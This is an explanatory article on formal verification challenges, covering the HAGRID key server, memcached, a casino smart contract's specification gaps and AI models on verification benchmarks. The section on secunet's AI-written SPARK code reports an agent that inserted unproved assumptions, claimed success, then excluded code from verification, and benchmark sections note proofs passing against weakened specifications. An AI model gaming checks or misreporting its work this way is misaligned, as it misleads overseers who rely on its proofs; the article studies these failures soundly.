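Like the filesystem proposal, the VerifyThis project concentrates on one application of manageable size. It left the form of the solution open, as the steam boiler problem did, which made the results hard to compare. The groups that worked on Mondex at least had a published formal model to start from.

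Huisman and colleagues wanted real, open-source software that a newcomer could understand and divide into parts. Its core function had to be simple and well understood, and the problems could not depend on one programming language. It also had to include problems suited to very different tools, from automatic checkers of runtime errors to tools for modelling protocols.

The organisers rejected several candidates for practical reasons. The arithmetic library GMP contained no concurrent algorithms, the Boost libraries for graphs and parallel programs were too complex, and a collection of textbook algorithms seemed too unrealistic. They rejected others because they were hard to specify. The cryptographic algorithms in Bouncy Castle, a Java library, would also need a lot of mathematics to verify. For Apache Hadoop and Thrill, two systems for distributed computation, the organisers could not tell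 what the desired properties would be.

The organisers picked a system whose main requirements fit on about four pages, so the teams would probably have more difficulty specifying software chosen for other reasons.

### A server for public keys

The chosen system was HAGRID, a server for public encryption keys. To send an encrypted e-mail, people need the recipient's public key, which they can look up on a key server. On the older servers, anyone could publish any number of keys for anyone else's address. An attacker could therefore trick people into encrypting messages with the wrong key, or attach so much data to a victim's address that mail programs struggled to process it.

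HAGRID prevents this by sending a confirmation code to the address before it publishes or removes anything. It has about 6,000 lines of Rust code, not counting the web framework and the encryption library. It was already in public use when the challenge began.

The server has four main operations: requesting an addition, requesting a removal, confirming a request and querying an address. Suppose Alice adds a key K and later removes it:

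| Step | Confirmed entries | Waiting for confirmation | Answer to a query for Alice's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks to add K | none | add K, code 17 | no key |
| She confirms code 17 | Alice: K | nothing | K |
| She asks to remove K | Alice: K | remove K, code 42 | K |
| She confirms code 42 | none | nothing | no key |

The organisers wrote requirements for each operation in English with a little mathematics. The manual containing them appears in the proceedings, *VerifyThis Long-term Challenge 2020* (Huisman, Monti and colleagues, 2020). For a query, any key returned must belong to the given address, and the answer must be "no key" exactly when the address has no entry.

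Even these short requirements have gaps. The postcondition for adding a key breaks off in dots twice, where it should cover a pair that is already in the database and a request that is already pending. The same dots appear in *The Long-term Challenge* (Huisman, Monti and colleagues, 2020), the slides for a follow-up meeting in November 2020. The requirements also conflict. If an address has several keys, a query may return any one of them, but once a user has confirmed a key, future queries are supposed to retrieve it until somebody deletes it. These statements cannot both hold literally for an address with two confirmed keys, because each query returns only one key. A team had to resolve such points before it could prove anything, and two teams could resolve them differently.

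### The eight missions

Huisman and colleagues divided the work into eight "missions". They are arranged here roughly by how much a team has to specify before it can start:

| Mission | What a team has to show | What it must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | no runtime errors, such as exceptions or undefined behaviour | no functional specification |
| Thread safety | threads do not access the same memory in conflicting ways or block each other forever | how threads share data |
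| Functionality | each operation does what the English requirements demand | a precondition and postcondition for each operation |
| Protocol | requests and confirmations happen in a permitted order | the permitted sequences of events |
| Refinement | an executable program follows from an abstract model | the abstract model |
| Non-functional properties | limits on running time and memory | the limits, and a way of measuring cost |
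| Privacy | queries return only exact matches, and deleted information stays irretrievable | what an outsider may learn |
| Randomness | confirmation codes are equally likely, hard to predict and never leaked | probabilities, and what an attacker can observe |

The manual that teams worked from had a slightly different list. For example, it included termination as a separate mission and omitted refinement.

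The safety mission suits the fully automatic tools that enter SV-COMP, because checking whether a Java program throws an unexpected exception requires no knowledge of key servers. For the missions at the other end of the table, much of the work is stating the property to be verified.

For example, secrecy usually requires comparing two runs of an operation, whereas an ordinary postcondition describes only one. If two servers differ only in a key that nobody has confirmed, an outsider who sends the same queries to both must receive the same answers. This kind of property is called non-interference. It is complicated here because the key's status changes. The key becomes public when its owner confirms it and should become private again when the owner deletes it, although other people may already have copied it. The organisers reported that deletion was an interesting challenge for methods based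 on non-interference.

The privacy mission also has two readings. The mission says that deleted information must not be retrievable from the server, while its accompanying example says that the server must keep no information about a deleted address. A server that stores old addresses in a file that no operation reads would meet the first condition but violate the second.

Randomness is harder still, because no single code can show whether the codes are random. The organisers rightly separated the requirement that all codes be equally likely from the requirement that they be hard to predict. If a server picks its first code at random and then counts upwards, each code, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number. But an attacker who requests a code for their own address and receives 500 knows that the next one will be 501, and can use it to confirm a key for someone else's address.

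### What the five teams handed in

Teams could analyse HAGRID's own code, write a new server that met the requirements, or build an abstract model. Huisman and colleagues give the end of March 2020 as the deadline, a month later than the manual. By then three teams had written and verified new servers, and two had worked on security with models:

| Tool | What the team built | What it showed | Main omissions |
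|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | a working server that keeps its data in memory | no runtime errors, functional postconditions, termination | privacy, concurrency, randomness, the web interface |
| Why3 | a working server that stores its data in files | the same three kinds of property | privacy, concurrency, randomness, the code that stores the data |
| KeY | two small Java versions of the core | the same three kinds of property | text strings, time-outs, networking |
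| ScalaCheck | a model of server, users and attacker | random tests of correctness and secrecy | a proof |
| SecC | an abstract model in Coq and Isabelle | a formal description, with a method for stating what may become public | a finished security proof |

The SPARK team, from the company AdaCore, verified 500 of the 1,300 lines in its program, which took the proof tool about a minute. To keep the proofs manageable, the team stored e-mail addresses in a separate table and had the main database refer to them by number. The code for serving web pages was unverified. To simplify the setup, the prototype displayed the confirmation link in the browser instead of e-mailing it. The team noted that a real server could not do this, because anyone could upload a key for a stranger's address and confirm it, which is the weakness HAGRID was built to remove. The proofs were still valid because they covered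 what happens once a confirmation code arrives, not who receives it.

The team also printed its contract (the precondition and postcondition) for confirming an addition. Write D for the set of confirmed pairs before the operation and D′ for the set afterwards. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the postcondition amounts to this:

- If the operation reports success, its code belongs to an earlier request to add some pair (e, k), and D′ = D ∪ {(e, k)}.
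- If the operation reports failure, D′ = D.

This postcondition rules out a server that adds the wrong key or loses an old one, but it is still weak. A server that rejected every code would satisfy it by always reporting failure and leaving the database unchanged. The team's program worked, so it evidently did not behave this way. Several teams had left the same kind of gap in the 2015 relaxed-prefix challenge, though they had 90 minutes and the SPARK team had months.

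The Why3 team, from the French research institute Inria and Université Paris-Saclay, wrote an abstract specification and proved that its program refines it, meaning that every step of the program corresponds to a step the specification permits. Automatic provers completed almost all of the proof. The hardest part was server startup, because the program has to check that the data on disk satisfies the invariant on which the other operations rely. The team said it had few people to spare for the project, and it thought a verified alternative to HAGRID with privacy and concurrency would have to begin with a significant allocation of staff.

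The KeY team's simpler version had 69 lines of code and 82 of specification, and KeY proved it without manual steps. The more modular version had 146 lines of code and 262 of specification, and it needed 89 manual steps. Both used whole numbers in place of addresses and keys. If the team had used Java strings, which are objects in memory, it would also have had to prove that each operation leaves unrelated objects unchanged.

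The team gave up on the requirement that a confirmation code work only if the server issued it recently. This is easy to program by storing the time of the request and comparing it with the clock. However, the precondition applies at the moment of the call, and the program reads the clock slightly later, so a code can expire in between. The team therefore dropped the time limit from both the program and the specification.

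The simpler KeY version departs from the printed requirements in another way. It stores only a user's latest request, so asking to delete a key cancels a pending addition. The manual requires deletion requests to preserve all pending confirmations. The team nevertheless wrote that both versions adhere to the requirements. The printed manual is dated June 2020, after the deadline, so the wording may have changed by then. If it did not, Mattias Ulbrich and Alexander Weigl, who were both organisers and members of the KeY team, helped to verify a program that violates requirements they had helped to write.

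Gidon Ernst and Lukas Rieger recorded each test as a history of uploads, confirmations and deletions. They used the history to work out which keys an outsider should be able to see, and compared this with the server's actual answers. The tests were random and did not amount to a proof, but no other submission tested the real HAGRID. Ernst and Rieger had begun to send the same tests to the Rust program and read back its confirmation e-mails, and their preliminary results showed nothing odd. Their own model keeps every key ever uploaded, including the addresses in it, so it could satisfy the milder reading of the privacy mission but not the stricter one.

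Ernst also worked with Toby Murray and Mukesh Tiwari on the submission for SecC, a verifier that can track which data an attacker may know. When a user confirms an address, the proof has to assume that the address is now public. An assumption in the wrong place would make a leak look permitted, so before each assumption the team added a check that the policy, stated only in terms of the program's inputs and outputs, allows the release. The main proof was still in progress when they submitted.

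The organisers had declared the event non-competitive, and it is difficult to see how they could have ranked these results. One point per mission would have given SPARK, Why3 and KeY the same score, although the Why3 server keeps its data after a restart, the SPARK server loses it, and the KeY programs have no network connection. The security teams chose harder properties, but one had tests and the other an unfinished proof. Onsite judges know that every team had the same 90 minutes, whereas these teams reported line counts and computing times but no working hours. Without those hours, it is also impossible to say whether the teams met the organisers' aim of verifying real systems "with acceptable effort".

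### Why the teams worked separately

The organisers had hoped that groups' results could be combined. For example, one group might prove that the protocol is correct while another proved that an implementation follows it. According to VerifyThis' *Timeline*, Wytse Oortwijn from the VerCors team published a model of the protocol for mCRL2 in September 2019, and a model in Event-B, a language for step-by-step refinement, was added to the website the same month. But nobody proved that any of the three verified servers followed either model.

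Huisman and colleagues found that participants used the mailing list and other channels less than expected, and that no new collaborations between different approaches or tools arose during the challenge. They suspected that the mailing list was a poor medium and recommended more meetings. The SecC submission came closest to a new collaboration, since it started from the testing project's Scala model, but Ernst belonged to both teams. AdaCore and Inria had registered as one team to build a server in SPARK, but their researchers submitted two separate servers.

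Groups from Twente, EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Utah registered on the VerifyThis website, but none of them appears among the five submissions. The Utah group was the only one to register a plan to verify HAGRID's own code, which it wanted to do by applying its verifier SMACK to the output of the Rust compiler.

Meetings helped somewhat. More than 30 people attended an online workshop in April 2020, where participants noticed that the request histories from the testing project could also be useful in specifying the verified servers, and agreed to keep working. By November the organisers were asking more basic questions, such as whether contracts were the right way to specify HAGRID.

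### Why a cache is not a map

After HAGRID and a series of discussions about a casino contract on a blockchain, the organisers announced a second full challenge in April 2023. The target was memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all use it. In *Proposal*, Ernst and Weigl (2023) wanted the new challenge to offer an easy start, technical depth later, and opportunities to share ideas and artefacts.

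The first goal was a faithful formal specification of memcached's external behaviour. In *2nd VerifyThis Long-term Challenge*, Ernst and Weigl proposed it as a separate deliverable that teams could share before proving anything about code. Other goals were to state properties of the whole system over time, to build a verified replacement, and to verify parts of the original C program.

Memcached is harder to specify than a simple map. In a simple map, once a client stores a value v under a key k, a query for k must return v until somebody changes or deletes the entry. Memcached also removes entries on its own, either because their time has run out or because it needs the space. Suppose a cache has room for two entries and always discards the one that has gone unused for longest. If a client stores a and b, reads a, and then stores c, the cache discards b. A query for b then finds nothing,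 although nobody deleted it and its time had not run out.

If the specification is weakened to let a query return either v or nothing, memcached satisfies it, but so does a server that never stores anything and answers every query with "not found". To rule that out, the specification has to restrict when an entry may disappear. It could allow this only when memory is short, but then it would have to model memory, and Ernst and Weigl wanted to keep implementation details out of the top-level model. A simple limit on total size might not be accurate either, because memcached groups values by size, and in its older scheme each group has its own list of recently used entries. Which entry disappears can therefore depend on the sizes of the other stored values.

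A specification that treated every memcached time-out as a lifetime in seconds would be simpler but incorrect. Memcached reads numbers up to 2,592,000, which is 30 days, as an entry's lifetime in seconds. It reads anything larger as an expiry date, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. If a client asks for a lifetime of 2,592,001 seconds, memcached sets the expiry date to January 1970, so the entry has already expired.

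Ernst and Weigl were not sure of all the details. They wrote that memcached "appears" to use one global counter for changes and "seems" to accept values of up to a megabyte. They supplied two reference programs, one in Python and one in Java, but warned that these might not be entirely faithful and asked readers to report differences. A team can check its specification against memcached only by reading documentation and code and running experiments.

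The memcached example of a property over time shows how easily a specification can miss a case. Under this property, an entry should be retrievable until its time-out and inaccessible afterwards, unless a client overwrites it or the cache evicts it for lack of space. The exceptions omit memcached's `delete` command, and its `touch` command changes an entry's time-out. Read literally, the property would be false for a server that handles both commands correctly.

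### What became of the memcached challenge

One substantial solution appeared within months. Bílý, Pereira and colleagues (2023) wrote a simplified memcached in Rust and announced in *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* that they would submit it to the challenge. Their version can communicate with programs written for the original if those programs use only the features it supports.

The proof connects the server to an abstract model through a "ghost lock", which exists only for the verifier and disappears when the program is compiled. Before the server receives or sends a message, it takes the lock, which gives it a view of the abstract state. When it releases the lock, it specifies the step it has just taken, such as receiving a command, and the verifier checks that the model permits this step.

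Bílý and colleagues began with a server that handled one connection at a time, then let it serve several clients at once, and finally replaced a single lock on the data with many smaller ones. The abstract model barely changed between versions. The last version has 181 lines of implementation, 377 of specification and proof annotations, and 235 for the model, and it took a little over six minutes to verify. The team also proved that, error handling aside, every connection keeps receiving responses as long as clients keep sending commands.

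This goes well beyond the HAGRID servers as engineering, none of which had a verified treatment of concurrency, but it avoids the hard part of specifying memcached. The server supports only storing, reading and deleting values, and the model represents the cache as a map from keys to optional values, with no step for expiry or eviction. The team also did not verify the code that reads and writes protocol messages. The simplification was reasonable for the team's aim of demonstrating a proof technique, but Ernst and Weigl had chosen memcached because a map does not describe it adequately.

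There is little sign of other results. Ernst and Weigl had planned to close the challenge with a track at ISoLA, a conference on formal methods, in autumn 2024. *SpecifyThis Bridging Gaps Between Program Specification Paradigms* (Ernst, Herber and colleagues, 2024) describes the related track that took place there, which was about bringing different styles of specification together. The VerifyThis timeline lists an online discussion of memcached in January 2024 but no solutions. *Verify This* (Ernst and Weigl, 2024), the conference paper on the challenge, has only two citations in its library record. Unlisted solutions may exist, though the website of a challenge meant to encourage sharing would normally include them.

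The onsite competition has continued, while the long-term series has become a series of talks. Since May 2024 its events have been about contract languages, the notations for writing preconditions and postconditions. There were three such talks in 2025, the last announced for October with Marieke Huisman as the speaker. In June 2026 the VerifyThis home page for the series still listed memcached as the current challenge, with no successor announced. The instructions there for new participants were still to look for bugs in HAGRID.

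## How can a proof succeed when the specification is wrong?

A verifier cannot find a mistake that a program shares with its specification. A well-documented example is the casino contract from the VerifyThis long-term series, which the organisers discussed between HAGRID and memcached. Several groups have verified versions of the casino since 2019, each with its own tool and specification, and their papers show what each proof covered and missed.

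### A casino that makes no profit

The casino is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Nobody can change such a program once it is in use, so mistakes are expensive. One player at a time bets on heads or tails. The operator first chooses a secret number, where even means heads and odd means tails, and publishes its hash, a code that lets others check the number later without revealing it now. The player then puts in a stake and guesses. Finally, the operator reveals the number, and the contract settles the bet.

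In 2019 Ahrendt, Bubel and colleagues, in *Verification of Smart Contract Business Logic*, presented the contract alongside a short legal text that it was meant to model. One clause sets the winnings at 80% of the stake, so a winner should get the stake back plus 80%. The program pays back twice the stake. For a stake of 100, and a player who guesses right half the time, the results are:

| | Legal text | Program |
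|---|---|---|
| Payout to a winner | 180 | 200 |
| Casino's result if the player wins | −80 | −100 |
| Casino's result if the player loses | +100 | +100 |
| Casino's expected profit per game | ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10 | ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0 |

Ahrendt and colleagues explicitly left aside whether the program complied with the legal text. This was reasonable, because they wanted to show that a verifier for Java could handle smart contracts. But their paper leaves the correct payout unclear. In the case study, they write that a winner receives the whole pot, which is the money the operator has put in, but in the conclusion they mention 1.8 times the bet.

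Another clause requires the casino to hold at least the stake plus the possible winnings during a game, which is 180 here. The program satisfies this because it rejects any stake larger than the pot, so with a stake of 100 it holds at least 200. A proof that the casino can always pay its winners would therefore succeed even though the payout is wrong. The legal text also says that the owner sets the stake, but the player chooses it in the program printed in *Modeling and Security Verification of State-Based Smart Contracts* (Mohajerani, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022).

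### Three failed proofs

The 2019 team translated the contract into Java and verified a selection of its methods with KeY. Utting and Kent (2021), in *Verification of a Smart Contract for a Simple Casino*, then translated the Java version into Whiley, a programming language with its own verifier, and set out to prove all of it. Whenever a proof failed, they looked for the cause. They found three inconsistencies:

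- The specification of `decideBet`, the method that settles a bet, gave a winner only the original stake. But `decideBet` calls `playerWins`, whose specification gave the winner twice the stake.
- `removeFromPot`, which lets the operator withdraw money, also allowed the caller to pay money in. Its specification described only a withdrawal.
- The methods that move money compared the amount with the receiver's balance when they should have used the sender's. A sender could therefore have paid out more than it had.

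Utting and Kent write that all three faults were in methods KeY had not verified. Yet the 2019 paper reports a proof for the public version of `removeFromPot`, with about 22,000 steps, 207 of them interactive. The two statements may be compatible, because the public method is a wrapper that calls an inner one. KeY normally handles such a call by using the inner method's specification, so it could have verified the wrapper without examining the faulty code inside.

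For a stake of 100, the specification of `decideBet` set the winner's payout at 100, the specification of `playerWins` set it at 200, and the legal text set it at 180. The failed proof showed that 100 and 200 could not both be right, but not which was wrong. Utting and Kent changed the 100 to 200, which matched the code. Whiley then verified all 24 functions of the contract in about four seconds.

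They knew that 200 was not the legal amount because they had read both documents and noticed the mismatch. They joke in their paper that this is a "non-profit casino". The mismatch did not make any proof fail, because the verifier did not check anything against the legal text.

The doubled payout has since become the standard description. A winning player's bet is doubled on the VerifyThis page prepared for a discussion in September 2021, and also in *A Hoare Logic with Regular Behavioral Specifications* (2022), which verifies the casino with SecC. Anyone who compares the program with these newer descriptions will find no discrepancy. Perhaps the organisers prefer a fair game, in which case the legal text is out of date and the program is right.

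### A winner who receives nothing

A more recent proof has a larger gap. Ahmed and Marmsoler (2025), in *Isabelle/Solidity*, verified the casino with a tool that lets Isabelle reason about Solidity, the language of the original contract. They proved that the contract's balance always covers what it might owe:

- While a bet is open, balance ≥ pot + bet, and bet ≤ pot.
- At all other times, balance ≥ pot.

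They also proved that each step of the game leads to the right next stage. After `decideBet`, for example, the casino is idle again. They did not include a postcondition about the payout.

The program they print contains these lines for a winning player:

```
pot = pot - bet;
bet = 0;
player.transfer(bet*2);
```

The second line sets the bet to zero, so as printed, the third transfers twice zero and a winner receives nothing, although Ahmed and Marmsoler describe the payout as double the bet. The machine-checked version, *Theory Casino* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has these lines in the same order. The order may be an editing mistake, or it may come from the simplified contract on the VerifyThis website, into which Wolfgang Ahrendt deliberately put security bugs. Setting the bet to zero before paying is a sensible precaution, because the receiver's program can call the casino again during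 the payment. Mohajerani and colleagues do the same, but they first save the bet in a temporary variable.

The proof is still valid. Suppose the pot holds 500 and the player stakes 100, so that the balance is 600. After a win, three different programs would leave these amounts:

| Program | Winner receives | Pot | Balance | Balance ≥ pot? | Balance = pot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0 | 400 | 600 | yes | no |
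| Double payout | 200 | 400 | 400 | yes | yes |
| Payout under the legal text | 180 | 420 | 420 | yes | yes |

All three satisfy the condition that Ahmed and Marmsoler proved. The stricter condition in the last column, which Utting and Kent had used, would have exposed the missing payout but would not have distinguished 180 from 200. It can also fail for a correct program, because money can reach a contract without that contract's code recording it. *Smart contract denial-of-service analysis using non-blocking verification* (Parekh, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2025) mentions one such case, in which someone destroys another contract. The balance can then exceed the pot, so "≥" is the more realistic condition.

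The direct remedy is to add a postcondition requiring the winner's balance to rise by twice the stake. With that clause, the proof for the printed program would have failed.

The SecC verification focused on the order of events. Its specification lists the permitted sequences of moves and ensures, for instance, that the operator cannot take money from the pot between a bet and its settlement. The events do not include amounts, so casinos that pay 0, 180 or 200 can all produce the same permitted sequence.

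### A winner who refuses the money

On Ethereum, the blockchain the casino was designed for, a payment to another program runs that program's code, which can reject the payment. If it does, Solidity's `transfer` command undoes the whole operation that contained the payment.

Suppose a player stakes 1 against a pot of 10,000, wins, and rejects the payout. The blockchain undoes `decideBet`, including the line that ends the game, so the bet remains open. While it is open, the operator can neither withdraw from the pot nor start a new game. The operator can call `decideBet` again, but if the player's program rejects the payout every time, the 10,000 stay locked in the contract permanently. The attack costs the player little more than the stake.

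Mohajerani and colleagues found this problem in 2022 with a model built by hand. Parekh and colleagues later generated a more detailed model from the source code and asked whether, from every situation the contract can reach, some continuation lets the operator withdraw money. They found the same problem and a sequence of 56 steps that leads to it.

Whether the property holds depends on what the model assumes about the player. If a player who has refused a payment might accept the next one, there is always a possible way out, and the property holds. Parekh and colleagues therefore added an attacker who never accepts a payment after refusing one, and the property fails against this attacker. They also verified a corrected contract, which records how much money each address may withdraw.

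Neither of the earlier proofs could have revealed the attack. Mohajerani and colleagues point out that the 2019 and 2021 work dealt only with safety properties, meaning that nothing bad happens, and not with whether the contract can always make progress. Utting and Kent also modelled only successful operations, so a refused payment cannot occur in their model.

The receiver of a payment can also call the casino contract before the payment is complete. For VerifyThis, Jonas Becker and Paula Herber modelled a version of the contract in which a player can claim the winnings if the operator takes too long to settle. In their model, the player can claim again while the casino is still transferring the money from the first claim. If the pot and the bet are both 100, the first claim reduces the pot to 0 and the second subtracts another 100. The contract's integers cannot be negative, so the recorded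 pot wraps around to a very large number. This error cannot appear in a model where every call finishes before the next one begins. Becker and Herber added a flag that makes the casino reject calls while it is busy, and could then prove that the pot no longer wraps around.

### Security software written by AI agents

The casino is a small teaching example, and some of its bugs are deliberate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar gaps in a much larger body of code. At the German company secunet, Philipp had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, including cryptographic algorithms and programs for encrypted connections. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote the code, the specifications and the proof hints, while a human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove,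 proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

That total includes 5,039 obligations for a human-written hash table. Elsewhere, GNATprove proved functional correctness for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key exchange method, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model prescribes. For every post-quantum algorithm (designed to resist quantum computers) and for the main logic of every connection protocol, it proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array, so a cipher that returned only zeros could pass.

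One defect was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. It comes in several sizes, called parameter sets, and its encoder packs the bits of a message into a table of numbers. The agent's encoder always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. It never overflowed or accessed memory outside its arrays, so the proofs succeeded. It also passed the official test values for the smallest set, and the mistake was exposed only by the test values for the larger sets.

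Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Both sides of a connection derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The standard and the agent's program had different orders:

- Standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- Agent's program: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a label for the key, and ‖ means that one value follows another. Swapping two inputs gives a completely different key. Every proof obligation succeeded because none of them specified the order of the inputs. The opening handshake worked too, since it uses H but not the derived keys. The mistake showed up when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have derived the same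 wrong keys.

Philipp also caught the agent avoiding proofs. When it could not prove some obligations for another post-quantum algorithm, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a fact without proof, then reported success. Philipp found this by reading the code and prohibited such uses of the command. The agent later excluded many parts of the code from verification instead. Banning such exclusions automatically was impractical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

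Despite these problems, the time savings are attractive. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and a similarly limited proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison illustrative. If the estimate is even roughly right, the scarce resource will be people who can check a specification against a standard.

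### Four kinds of failure

The cases differ in what was wrong with the specification, and so in what would have helped:

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | no clause about the casino's payout, or about the order of inputs to an SSH key | add the clause |
| Precondition too strong | a payout guaranteed only to players who already have enough money | widen the guarantee to ordinary cases |
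| Wrong property | a payout of 200 where the legal text says 180 | replace the clause after checking the source |
| Wrong model of the environment | payments that nobody can refuse | model what the surroundings can really do |

The Java version of `playerWins` has an overly strong precondition. Its specification guarantees a normal payout only if the *player's* balance is at least twice the stake. A player who stakes 100 and has 50 left fails this condition, so the specification prescribes an error instead of the payout of 200. The condition should have been on the casino's balance, as it is in Utting and Kent's version. The code of the methods for moving money contained the same mistake, so it agreed with the specification on this point.

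In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition. If a maximum search requires an array of negative length, any code for it can be proved correct, because there is no input on which it has to work. An unproved assumption can have the same effect if it is false, which is why the agent's shortcut was dangerous.

Preconditions are especially risky in a smart contract because anyone can call its public methods with any input. Utting and Kent turned many of the original contract's run-time checks into preconditions, so their proofs do not cover calls that violate them. Franck Cassez presented a Dafny version at the last VerifyThis session on the casino. According to VerifyThis' *Finalisation of the Casino Example* (2023), the methods in this version undo any call that violates a precondition, so the verified model also describes what happens to invalid calls.

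The categories are not always clearly separate. GNATprove correctly proved that FrodoKEM was free of run-time errors, but the specification did not require the encoding to be correct. Philipp presents the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification, although the problem was a missing property. A reviewer can find a wrong clause by reading the specification, but has to know the standard to notice that a clause is missing.

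A timing leak could count as either a missing property or a gap in the model of the program. A program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret, for example if it compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker can then infer from the running time how many letters were right. Adding a clause about results to the specification would not rule out the leak, because the usual model of a program does not include time. Philipp used separate tools that test for timing differences. The proofs also concern the SPARK source code, whereas the computer runs the output of an unverified compiler, so a compiler error could invalidate their guarantees.

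### What proof does catch

The proofs are still useful. Utting and Kent's three discoveries were real contradictions between one specification and another, or between a specification and the code, and two involved code that moved money incorrectly. A proof attempt can find such contradictions in cases that nobody thought to test. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software repairs, reports that hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught.

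Trying to prove a program correct can also expose errors in its specification. In *Vero* (2026), another benchmark, AI agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or false for the given program. This uncovered 38 confirmed defects, including missing conditions on the permitted inputs.

How much a proof attempt catches depends on the direction of the mistake. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined what happened when AI systems had to prove programs correct against reference specifications, 81 of which were flawed. During the proofs, Claude reported errors in 44 specifications, GPT-5.4 in 41 and Kimi in 39, and every one of those specifications was indeed flawed. However, the systems also completed many proofs against flawed specifications, particularly when the flaw made the specification weaker:

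| System | Proofs completed against 17 weakened specifications | Proofs completed against 64 with other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 20 |
| Kimi | 8 | 16 |

The difference for Kimi could be due to chance, but the pattern is to be expected, because leaving a requirement out of the specification makes the proof easier.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications alongside the prose. GNATprove could then have found the SSH mistake, because the code would have contradicted the standard. Somebody would still have to check that the formal standard is correct, but they could do it once for everyone who implements it.

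## What happened when AI systems attempted these challenges?

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models on 41 challenges from VerifyThis competitions held between 2011 and 2024, divided into 154 tasks. The models failed almost all of them. For each task, a model received an English description, often with pseudocode, and had to write the specification, the program and the proof. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed 3.62% of the tasks on its first attempt and 9.37% after four more attempts, in which it could use the verifier's error messages.

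Each model had to attempt every task in seven verifiers, for a total of 1,078 combinations. Of these, o3-mini passed 39 at first and 101 in the end. Averaging over all seven verifiers is harsh, because a human team picks the one tool it knows best. Of the 154 tasks, o3-mini passed none with VeriFast (a verifier for C and Java), 33 with Verus (for Rust) and 39 with CBMC (for C). But CBMC, like CIVL and mCRL2, explores a program's runs only up to a limit, so a pass with it may cover only small inputs.

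Much of the trouble was with notation. Most failed attempts did not compile, so the verifier never tried a proof. Even with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the better models in this respect, only about a quarter of first attempts compiled.

In other ways, the test helped the models. Solutions to many of the challenges had been public for years, and at least one description contained a strong hint. The description of the 2011 maximum search included the organisers' reasons for choosing the problem, with the remark that the largest element always stays in the remaining search space. The KIV team used this invariant in Turin, and Claude's Verus solution uses it too. Claude's postcondition is also complete: the returned index is inside the array, and no element is larger than the one at that index.

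### What counted as a pass

A task counted as passed if the verifier returned no errors within a minute. Nobody had to compare the specification with the English text. A maximum search that always returns 0 would therefore have passed if its postcondition were weak enough.

Deng and colleagues knew this, and asked each model whether its own specification matched the problem. Averaged over the nine models, the answer was yes for about 43% of the passes after feedback. The models differed widely, as the four with the most passes show:

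| Model | Passed after feedback | Share of passes the model itself approved | Passed and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 9.37% | 82% | about 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.98% | 45% | about 3.6% |
| o4-mini | 7.98% | 36% | about 2.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.88% | 16% | about 1.3% |

The contrast is sharpest for Verus, where Llama approved one of its 27 passes and o3-mini approved 31 of its 33. Perhaps o3-mini wrote much better specifications or judged them much more leniently. The self-assessments do not show which, because each model judged its own specifications.

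Deng and colleagues therefore read some of the successful solutions themselves, though they do not say how many. They found most models honest, and found no case in which a model had rejected a specification that matched the problem. The rejections were probably correct, so more than half of the passes probably proved something other than what the task required. The check is much less reassuring about the approvals, particularly because the researchers made an exception for o3-mini, the top scorer. They describe their results as an optimistic upper bound, which seems right. The true success rate was below 9.37%, but it is hard to say how far below.

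The same problem affects a second test, in which Deng and colleagues took human solutions to the challenges, removed part of each, and asked the models to fill the gap. After feedback, the models succeeded in 9.5% of cases when the specification was missing and 6.3% when the loop invariants and other proof hints were missing. Deng and colleagues conclude that models are better at saying what a program should do than at finding invariants. However, the two figures measure success by different standards, because a weak specification could pass, whereas an invariant had to be strong enough to prove a postcondition that somebody else had written.

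No one seems to have published results for newer models on these 154 tasks. The nine models tested are all well over a year old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Most later tests used other problems and supplied the specification.

### Proving what somebody else has specified

The largest of these later results concerns *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming contest problems, each with a Rust program and an expert-reviewed specification. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved only about 14% of the programs correct at the first attempt. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 correct.

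Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. Their system translates the program into Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, and turns each specification into one or more Lean theorems. An AI agent (a model that can edit files, run programs and try again) then writes the proofs.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a whole number. The program takes digits off the end of `cur` and appends them to `res`. For 123 the run looks like this:

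| Moment | cur | res | Result of reversing the rest of cur and appending it to res |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 | 321 |
| After one pass | 12 | 3 | 321 |
| After two passes | 1 | 32 | 321 |
| After three passes | 0 | 321 | 321 |

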